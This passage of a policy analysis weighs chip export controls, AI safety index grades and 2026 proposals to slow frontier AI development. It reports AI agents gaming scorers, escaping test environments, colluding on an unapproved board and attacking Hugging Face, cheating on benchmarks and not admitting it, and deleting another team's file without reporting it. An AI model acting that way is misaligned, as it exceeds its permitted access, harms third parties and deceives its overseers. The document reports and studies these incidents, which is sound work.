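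The leading companies' testing also has gaps. None of the nine companies tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. OpenAI's staff had been using its model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. This delay matters because an accident could start inside the company before the model is released.

### Four companies weaken their pledges

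Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if rivals release risky models without similar protections. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its pause commitments and that Meta had also backslid. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined every other company's framework.

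This could become a behaviour effect, because a company whose pledge depends on its competitors can weaken it to match the least careful competitor it takes into account. If that competitor is Chinese, export controls should make the pledge easier to keep, because the competitor is further behind. However, Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and export controls do not slow the race among those three. All four companies weakened their pledges while the controls were in force. They might have done so sooner without the controls, but a lead of several months over China did not prevent it.

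### Disclosure, surveys and Western norms

The most serious objection to the index is that it may measure openness instead of safety. The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would get much the same grade as one that doesn't test. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful.

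The survey adds to the problem, because answering it seems to raise a company's score a little, though this can't account for the ranking. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Meta had not answered the previous survey, and its score rose by 0.22 when it took part. xAI had answered the previous one, and its score fell by 0.52 when it stopped. But DeepSeek's score fell by more than xAI's although it answered neither survey, and Z.ai's fell although it answered both.

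Comparing domains shows more clearly how much disclosure matters. In information sharing, two leading American developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got a B-, while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D and DeepSeek a D-. In current harms, which depends more on how the models and products behave, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Z.ai and Alibaba a C-, Meta and DeepSeek a D-, and xAI an F. On that evidence, Z.ai and Alibaba trail OpenAI and Google DeepMind much further in information sharing than in how their models and products behave.

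Published safety documentation still matters. The index's "current harms" domain covers everyday problems such as biased or harmful answers, and a model can do well on those benchmarks while being very useful to someone planning an attack. Only a test for that specific danger would reveal it, and if a developer has published no such test, outsiders have no reason to assume it ran one.

Some of the indicators suit Western companies better. Of the ten indicators in information sharing, one concerns a G7 reporting scheme and another concerns the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and China is in neither the G7 nor the EU. Two more reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute tries to compensate by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain. It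 may overcompensate, since it says the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several panel members share its worries. These views probably lower every developer's grade more than they change the ranking. Mistral complained to Axios that the approach penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. A developer of open models can hardly do well on the indicator for protecting safeguards from later training. But anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, so the low grade reflects a real weakness.

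The index also leaves out some important developers. Its companies were selected partly from an April 2026 leaderboard and do not include Moonshot, whose Kimi models have since become the strongest open models. Its evidence ends before Z.ai and Moonshot became more cautious about releases over the summer and before the worst American incidents came to light. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, on 100 indicators, but it can't settle the main objection because it is designed to measure only transparency.

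### What Chinese developers promise and what the law requires

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and be open about what the models can and can't do. The promises resemble those that Zhipu and Western companies made at an international summit in Seoul earlier that year.

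The big difference is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published frameworks with thresholds and planned responses, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not. The index gave the Chinese companies a little credit for signing commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

China has a detailed framework of this kind, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, for dangers including hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory can test other developers' models against the framework but can't make those developers delay a release.

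DeepSeek has published some safety testing. The version of its R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o, and higher when the model ran behind DeepSeek's own filter. This was more than DeepSeek had disclosed before, but it came eight months after R1's release, and people who run the open weights don't get the filter. The V4 documentation includes no risk tests, which suggests that DeepSeek does not publish them routinely.

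Z.ai goes further than the other two. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute credited it with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored and being willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. In the summer edition, reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing how often its models misbehave and for how it handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

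Chinese companies also face stricter legal duties than their lack of frameworks might suggest. According to the Future of Life Institute, binding national rules cover algorithm registration, security assessments before deployment, labels on AI-generated content, records of where training data came from, and the questions a model must refuse. Regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, suspend its service or revoke its licence. A 2025 national standard sets out how to carry out the security assessment. It is formally voluntary, but companies treat it as binding because regulators use it to judge compliance.

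None of these binding rules explicitly addresses frontier risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The documents that do are drafts or guidance:

- A draft Shanghai standard lists malware, chemical and biological weapons, deception and self-replication as dangerous abilities. A later article narrows the required tests to hacking.
- The national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular tests for loss of control and safeguards for knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Companies face no penalty for ignoring it.
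- Shenzhen requires risk assessments for high-risk AI without saying which risks to assess, and its rules don't reach DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, which are based elsewhere.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. Part of what the index counts as good American practice therefore already is, or soon will be, a legal duty. Developers in California must disclose their tests for catastrophic risks, but they largely decide for themselves what to do about the results. A Chinese regulator, by contrast, can stop a release over political content but has no binding test for weapons.

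It is hard to say which system makes companies more careful. The institute doubts that anyone knows whether companies are more likely to honour voluntary pledges, which are common in the United States, or draft rules that the Chinese government has not yet enacted. The retreat of the four American developers is evidence against relying on pledges. The Chinese state also has a power that most American regulators lack. If Beijing made its guidance on frontier risks binding, DeepSeek's practices could change within months.

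### xAI and the largest data centre

xAI, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* notes is now called SpaceXAI, is the strongest counterexample to the view that American compute is in careful hands. By Epoch AI's estimate of its size relative to Huawei's Horinger campus, the company's Colossus 2 site has the processing power of about 1.2 million H100s. That is about two-fifths of ChinaTalk's estimate for everything Chinese developers could use at the end of 2025, including chips they smuggled or rented.

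The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI has published a framework with some useful thresholds and threat descriptions, which puts it ahead of DeepSeek on that point. But the framework doesn't identify who has the authority to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and no procedure links a breach to the release decision. The documentation for Grok 4.1 included no risk level for the model and no results on whether it could automate AI research.

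The reviewers also gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale. No Chinese company scored as low in that domain.

Export controls could easily benefit xAI. When the United States stops Nvidia from selling a chip to Alibaba, Nvidia can sell it to someone else, and a company that builds the largest data centre in the world is an obvious buyer. The rules do not consider how careful an American buyer is. (xAI may rent some of its chips to other developers, so the size of Colossus 2 overstates how much compute goes into Grok.)

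### When well-equipped developers lose control

OpenAI scores far better than xAI, yet it caused one of the most serious known AI accidents of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face. Its agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they escaped an environment that was supposed to be offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 2026).

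The Next Web (2026) reported in August that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all escaped test environments in recent weeks and hacked real companies. A configuration error also left the test environment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 connected to the internet. Kimi K3 found that it could reach the code-hosting site GitHub and used it to cheat, but did not attack anyone.

This record doesn't show that Chinese models are safer. The American models were unreleased or running with weakened safeguards, whereas anyone could already download Kimi K3. Developers that run more tests also discover more accidents, and Chinese companies may have had some that nobody reported. But the incidents do show a danger of having a lot of compute. Running 1,200 agents at once takes many chips, so a developer with few chips could not easily have an accident on that scale. The index's evidence ended almost seven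 weeks before OpenAI's admission, so its score of 2.28 does not reflect the attack.

OpenAI still discloses a great deal. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate sections on how staff use the models, on hacking and biological abilities, and on whether the models can themselves improve AI. None of the Chinese companies in the index publishes anything comparable.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they take a forbidden or deceptive shortcut. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported doing so. Gray Swan has tested 20 models so far.

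| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0 to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Z.ai, Moonshot and others | 16.6 to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan did test Chinese models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were among the worst, but that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse. The order roughly matches the index, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top, the Chinese developers well below them and xAI near the bottom. The result is useful support for the index's ranking on this one kind of behaviour because Gray Swan ran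 the models itself and did not depend on what companies choose to disclose.

The exact rates are less certain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and adds that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers. Google's models cheated in 8.0% to 62.8% of runs, so a single score for each developer hides wide variation.

Another set of tests reversed the order of the top two. In July the UK AI Security Institute reported how often five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat on its hacking tests, counting actions such as searching the internet for answers or attacking systems outside the task. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating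 cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked. OpenAI's models may have improved by December, or they may cheat more when the task is hacking.

The British institute tested no Chinese models in that study. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers, including China's DeepSeek, on tasks that let an agent skip a check or tamper with the code that grades it. A Claude model had the lowest rate of these exploits, at 0%.

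### Weighting the scores by compute

Overall safety is S = sum of (share × practice score). No reliable figures exist for each developer's share, so the calculation below uses compute as a stand-in. It also assumes that the five American developers split American compute equally and that the three Chinese developers split Chinese compute equally.

Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to raise the American advantage in compute from 6 times to 12. The Chinese share then falls from one-seventh to one-thirteenth, so 6.6% of the frontier changes hands. The American scores average 1.784 and the Chinese scores 0.740, which gives:

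S before = (6 × 1.784 + 0.740) ÷ 7 = 1.635

S after = (12 × 1.784 + 0.740) ÷ 13 = 1.704

Doubling the American advantage therefore raises S by 0.069, less than a quarter of the step from a C to a C+. The effect is small because Chinese developers start with only a seventh of the compute.

The result depends heavily on which American developers gain. The table also shows the calculation repeated with only the grades for current harms, to check how much disclosure affects the result.

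| Who gains the 6.6% | Change in S, overall scores | Change in S, current harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind equally | +0.104 | +0.057 |
| All five American developers equally | +0.069 | +0.007 |
| xAI alone | −0.006 | −0.090 |

If xAI gains all the share that Chinese developers lose, the benefit disappears. The fall of 0.006 is too small to be meaningful, and the winter scores would have given a rise of 0.009. On current harms alone, the frontier gets clearly worse if xAI gains all of that share, and hardly changes if all five American developers gain equally. So the case that controls improve safety by changing who holds the compute depends mainly on the three leading developers, and on the assumption that their frameworks and published tests reflect real care about safety.

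Competition within the United States can matter as much as competition with China. xAI scores 1.42 points below the average of the other four American developers. If it took about 5% of the frontier from them, the shift would cancel the whole gain from doubling the American lead. Export controls don't prevent such a shift, and a rule that slowed only the more careful American companies could cause one.

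The sum relies on imperfect inputs. Letter grades show who did better, but a step from an F to a D may not reduce danger as much as a step from a C to a B. The equal split is certainly wrong, and the Chinese average leaves out Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent, which may be better or worse than the three in the index. A developer's compute is also a poor guide to the danger from its openly released models, because other people supply the chips to run them.

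After the shift in shares, American developers hold 92% of the frontier, so a fall of only 0.075 in their average score would cancel the gain from the shift. Their average fell by 0.082 between the winter and summer editions. New reviewers and indicators may explain some of that fall, but it came entirely from xAI's lower score, as the average of the other four rose slightly.

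## The 2026 proposals to slow the frontier

Export controls may do little to change how careful the average frontier developer is, but they could still improve safety by giving American developers more time for safety work. If American developers are well ahead of Chinese ones, they can slow down to do that work and still stay ahead. This is probably the best safety argument for the controls, but it holds only if developers use their lead for safety work.

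In 2026 some people at frontier AI companies began to say that they wanted to slow down. IFP recounts that in July over 1,300 employees of these companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Four days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that night.

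### Why Amodei changed his mind

As recently as January, Amodei had thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, according to Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). Anthropic had also raised the common objection to compute restrictions in its own case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes its statement that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else.

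Amodei changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. AI was advancing faster mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Amodei thinks a group of agents with the same faults as those in the July attack and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

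Amodei also explains why he didn't support a slowdown in 2023, when others first called for one. It was unclear then how anyone would use the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that matter, and researchers can study why and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend).

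If Amodei is right, the export controls did little for safety in their early years, because American developers had no good use for the time they gained. The controls' value for safety now depends on whether those developers still have a lead, since they can now use it. A problem with his reasoning is that someone could always argue for slowing down a little later, because next year's models should be even more informative to study than this year's. The best time to slow down is after models become worth studying and before they become too dangerous to study safely, but nobody knows how long that period is.

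### What he proposes

The September plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some of this difficult, so governments would have to help.
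3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The evaluators come first because no company can trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

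The speed limit, the most concrete proposal, would require a developer that finishes a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The developer could presumably still study the model during that time. Developers have used AI for routine engineering for years, and Amodei wants to allow that while preventing a chain of models that build one another without human understanding.

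Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

### Why he wants chip controls too

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because China would get ahead if they slowed more. Anything that sets Chinese developers back therefore gives democracies more time to slow down.

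Amodei's proposal to slow American AI came with a request to restrict Chinese AI. In September he urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November he backed three chip bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). On 6 December he opposed any pause that did not include China (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*). He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, in which export controls would constrain China and Beijing would limit its own developers because AI threatens the Communist Party.

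The American lead leaves little time for a slowdown. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the American compute advantage, which the lag formula suggests would add about three months. The resulting lead of 9 to 15 months would only just reach the "year or two" Amodei hopes for, and American developers would have to use up the entire lead to get that time.

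Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument. Stan reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that the company competes with Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic was campaigning for the controls long before it proposed to slow down. Testifying to the Senate for the company in December, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic credited the controls with protecting the democracies' lead in compute. But the company has also given up some business for its position, since it refuses customers anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities.

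Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it loses Chinese customers under the controls and a slowdown could reduce demand for chips everywhere. Jensen Huang spoke out against slowing down two days before Amodei's September essay. Both companies recommend what suits their business, so their claims are worth checking against the numbers.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US can slow frontier AI development without endangering its national security. This could mean, for example, capping the compute that developers use for research while letting them continue to sell their existing models. He thinks America's main advantage is its lead of several years in compute, and that its lead of a few months in research matters less. He assumes, without arguing for it,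 that slowing development is good for safety.

Parrack starts from an estimate that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. One leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which implies that China's compute is more concentrated in its leading companies. More chips let a developer run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so research doesn't speed up in proportion. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute may make research about 1.9 times as fast if the two developers' models are equally capable.

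Those two numbers are close to a square-root rule:

ratio of research speeds = √(ratio of compute)

The square root of 3.5 is 1.87. One pair of numbers doesn't establish a general law, but the rule shows roughly how much compute a developer could spare. The American developer would need 1 ÷ 3.5, or 29%, of its compute to match its Chinese counterpart's research speed, and could use the rest for safety and security. Parrack also suggests using twice as much compute for research as the Chinese side. That would take 57% of the American developer's compute and, by the square-root rule, make its research about 1.4 times as fast as its rival's, so its lead would still grow.

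He adds that compute has uses beyond research. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many copies to do work or defend against cyberattacks. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses ((9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5). This assumes that American developers divide that research effort among themselves. If four of them each matched the whole Chinese effort, the ratio would be 14.

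The step from compute to speed is the weakest part of the calculation, because recent history doesn't show it. If a leading American developer had been researching 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival, a 6-month lead would have grown to almost 17 months within a year. Instead, the British AI Security Institute found that open models' lag in hacking was still four or five months in late 2026. Followers avoid much of the research by distilling stronger models and reading published papers. Parrack would reply that compute increases research speed more as AI does more of the research, which makes 1.9 a forecast. He also concedes that the American lead is illusory if China can distil models or steal their weights, and counts the time to improve security among the benefits of pacing.

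### Pooled chips, failed controls and a lead lost by accident

Parrack considers three ways in which his argument could fail, and his own figures show how serious each of them is.

China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept competing with one another. An American developer with a fifth of its country's compute would then have 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project and, by the square-root rule, would research about 1.3 times as fast. A developer with less than a ninth would research more slowly than the Chinese project. Pooling would therefore remove most of the room for a slowdown, though China would have to take chips from every other use.

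Export controls might also fail while America is slowing down. The table shows how the room for pacing depends on the national advantage in compute. It scales Parrack's 3.5 in proportion to that advantage and applies the square-root rule.

| US compute relative to China | Leading US developer's edge | Research speed | Share of its compute needed to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 4.7 times | 2.2 times | 21% |
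| 9 times | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 29% |
| 6 times | 2.3 times | 1.5 times | 43% |
| 3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 86% |

Rhodium put the current advantage at 6 times, counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, so Parrack's figure of 9 may be too high. At 6 times, an American developer could still slow down considerably. At 3 times, the low end of Rhodium's range for 2030, it would need nearly all its compute to keep pace. Anyone who relies on Parrack's case for pacing therefore has a strong reason to want effective controls.

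The United States could also lose its lead by misjudging how fast China was moving. A slowdown that caps research compute is easier to reverse than one that cancels data centres, because the developer still owns the chips and can move them back to research. Keeping research at twice the Chinese level would also leave some margin for error. But American officials would need to know roughly what that level was, and a Chinese developer could keep its best model in-house. If AI research is accelerating, a mistake that takes a few months to notice could significantly reduce the American lead.

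Parrack also argues that pacing may cause no delay at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and it notified more than 100 organisations of misconduct by its agents. A steadier developer might have avoided some of this. That is plausible, but nobody can tell whether a slower OpenAI would have found the same faults earlier or later.

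### If only the careful developers slow down

Parrack's argument relies on a compute lead over China, so it doesn't address the most direct form of the original objection, in which a careful American developer slows down while its American rivals don't. Those rivals have similar amounts of compute. A developer with no compute advantage (an edge of one) needs 100% of its compute to keep pace, so any cap would make it fall behind. xAI's owner has the world's largest data centre and would be well placed to take advantage.

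The AI Safety Index grades give a rough idea of how much safety could be lost. The table shows how overall safety, S, changes for every ten percentage points of frontier development that move from developers who slow down to those who don't, assuming an equal split within each group.

| Who slows down | Who gains | Change in S |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | −0.05 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Meta and xAI | −0.13 |
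| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The three Chinese developers | −0.16 |
| All five American developers | The three Chinese developers | −0.10 |

If Anthropic slows down alone and its closest rivals take its place, this does little harm because their grades are similar. It is worse if the three most careful companies slow down together, because the companies that gain are much less careful. To make up for losing ten points to Meta and xAI, the three would have to raise their average grade by about 0.3, or one step, such as from a C+ to a B−. These calculations leave out the value of the extra time.

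A law that binds every American developer would prevent most of this shift. China could still gain share, but with several times as much compute, the United States could slow all its developers and still keep pace. The compute lead would not offset a slowdown that covers only volunteers.

The US government has already held back American developers. According to Parekh, in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Both companies are among the more careful developers, so domestic restrictions like these could shift the frontier toward less careful ones, although twenty days is probably too short to have shifted it far.

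Amodei also replies that a careful leader changes how other companies behave. He tells recruits who choose Anthropic for some safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Such a behaviour effect could outweigh the lost share. There is some evidence for it. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had embedded METR staff, and a month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. However, OpenAI had just had a series of serious accidents and had its own reasons to invite assessors in.

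The race to the top also gives Anthropic a reason not to slow down, since Amodei thinks the leading company has the most influence. He admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. He notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

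### Waiting periods and compute caps

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has tried to estimate how long such limits would delay that progress. In August, its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement. Lifland (2026) then applied the group's model to Amodei's proposals in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The resulting figures are medians of very wide ranges.

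| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days with each new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Even then, it would delay American companies by less than the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei thinks they lead China. On these estimates, the United States could impose the waiting period on all its developers and probably stay ahead even if China did not impose one.

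Lifland would prefer to cap the compute that developers use for AI research. Amodei is more interested in blocking models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. That requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland thinks such judgements would be contested because the science of risk assessment is too immature. Regulators can count chips more easily, but they would still have to decide which experiments count as safety research, and developers would have a strong incentive to classify other work that way.

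### How developers have used their lead so far

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best evidence that a developer will use its lead to work on safety. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work. Better security could also protect the lead, since anyone who stole the weights would catch up immediately.

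The delay did little to slow down AI, though. Lifland estimates that it pushed back dangerous abilities by two or three days, or slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continued. The 14-day wait should do more if the company keeps it, which it hasn't promised to do. Two to four weeks is 4% to 15% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Le Grand Continent called the September commitments the first unilateral steps by any developer, but modest ones.

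OpenAI's pauses were longer in some respects but less voluntary. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models, after one of them gained limited internet access. It made changes during that pause and now trains frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These pauses followed accidents, so they show that OpenAI will stop when something goes wrong. They are weaker evidence on whether a lead over China makes it more careful, because a developer with no lead might also have had to stop.

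Meanwhile, progress accelerated. OpenAI has published its base models' loss, which measures how well they predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from those figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, six weeks now bring as much improvement as almost ten months used to. A six-week delay is therefore a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, as Amodei says, but a few weeks of pauses hardly offset a sevenfold acceleration. Dangerous abilities may not have grown as fast as the models' ability to predict code.

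While they were ahead of China, four leading American developers also weakened their pledges to pause. Together with the acceleration, this suggests that they have used most of their lead to compete with one another. They have used only weeks of it for safety, mostly in the second half of 2026. If the controls are to improve safety by giving developers more time, a law requiring them to use that time for safety would help more than another few months of lead.

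### Critics of pacing

Some critics think even this much caution helps China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by making the open-weight model that everyone builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. A system that requires inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model is incompatible with open weights. China already leads in open weights, he argues, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months.

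Leavy's point about open weights is the stronger one. If American rules discourage open release, people who want open models will use Chinese ones, and the safety of those models will depend on Chinese developers. A compute lead doesn't prevent that. But it isn't clear that more American open-weight models would make the world safer, because nobody could recall those either. Whether his worry about superintelligence is justified depends on how long the slowdown lasts. A delay of two to five months would still leave the United States ahead if Amodei is right about the size of the lead.

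Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies set the pace of frontier development. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which wants the government to require practices the company already follows. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public, which happened on 19 November. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can fine the bank. He predicts that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before both firms collapsed.

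Amodei's November proposals partly address Karpf's doubts about evaluators' independence. Amodei asks for a law that would require evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block dangerous models, and he says complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. For now, Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. If a company can end this access, Karpf's doubts remain reasonable until the law exists.

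Bauschard worries more about how China would react to the lead itself. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a better model would turn into military dominance. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself in the September essay by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that it will keep obeying governments.

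Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it succeeded. So far Beijing has only criticized Amodei's essay, calling it proof of American technological hegemony. But if the risk is real, it grows with the lead, so a policy that adds three months for safety work could also make a crisis more likely during those months.

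Lifland thinks that learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years of slower development, longer than any plausible lead would allow, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Amodei calls China's chances of joining a pause "very low" but adds that "we should try". Lifland's fallback is close to Amodei's policy. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and try to slow China down to gain more time.

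## Chip controls and US-China contacts on AI safety

Amodei wants the US to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping advanced chips out of the country. Critics of the controls think these two aims conflict. If they are right, the controls could make Chinese developers less careful by damaging the contacts through which safety practices spread. Worse relations could affect American developers too.

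### How controls could make developers less careful

Chip controls could convince Beijing that American concern about AI safety is a cover for containing China, leading it to discount warnings it would otherwise take seriously. Chinese researchers who argue for caution could lose influence because their advice would resemble that of the country restricting China's access to chips. Chinese developers could also lose contact with foreign testers and learn more slowly what others have found.

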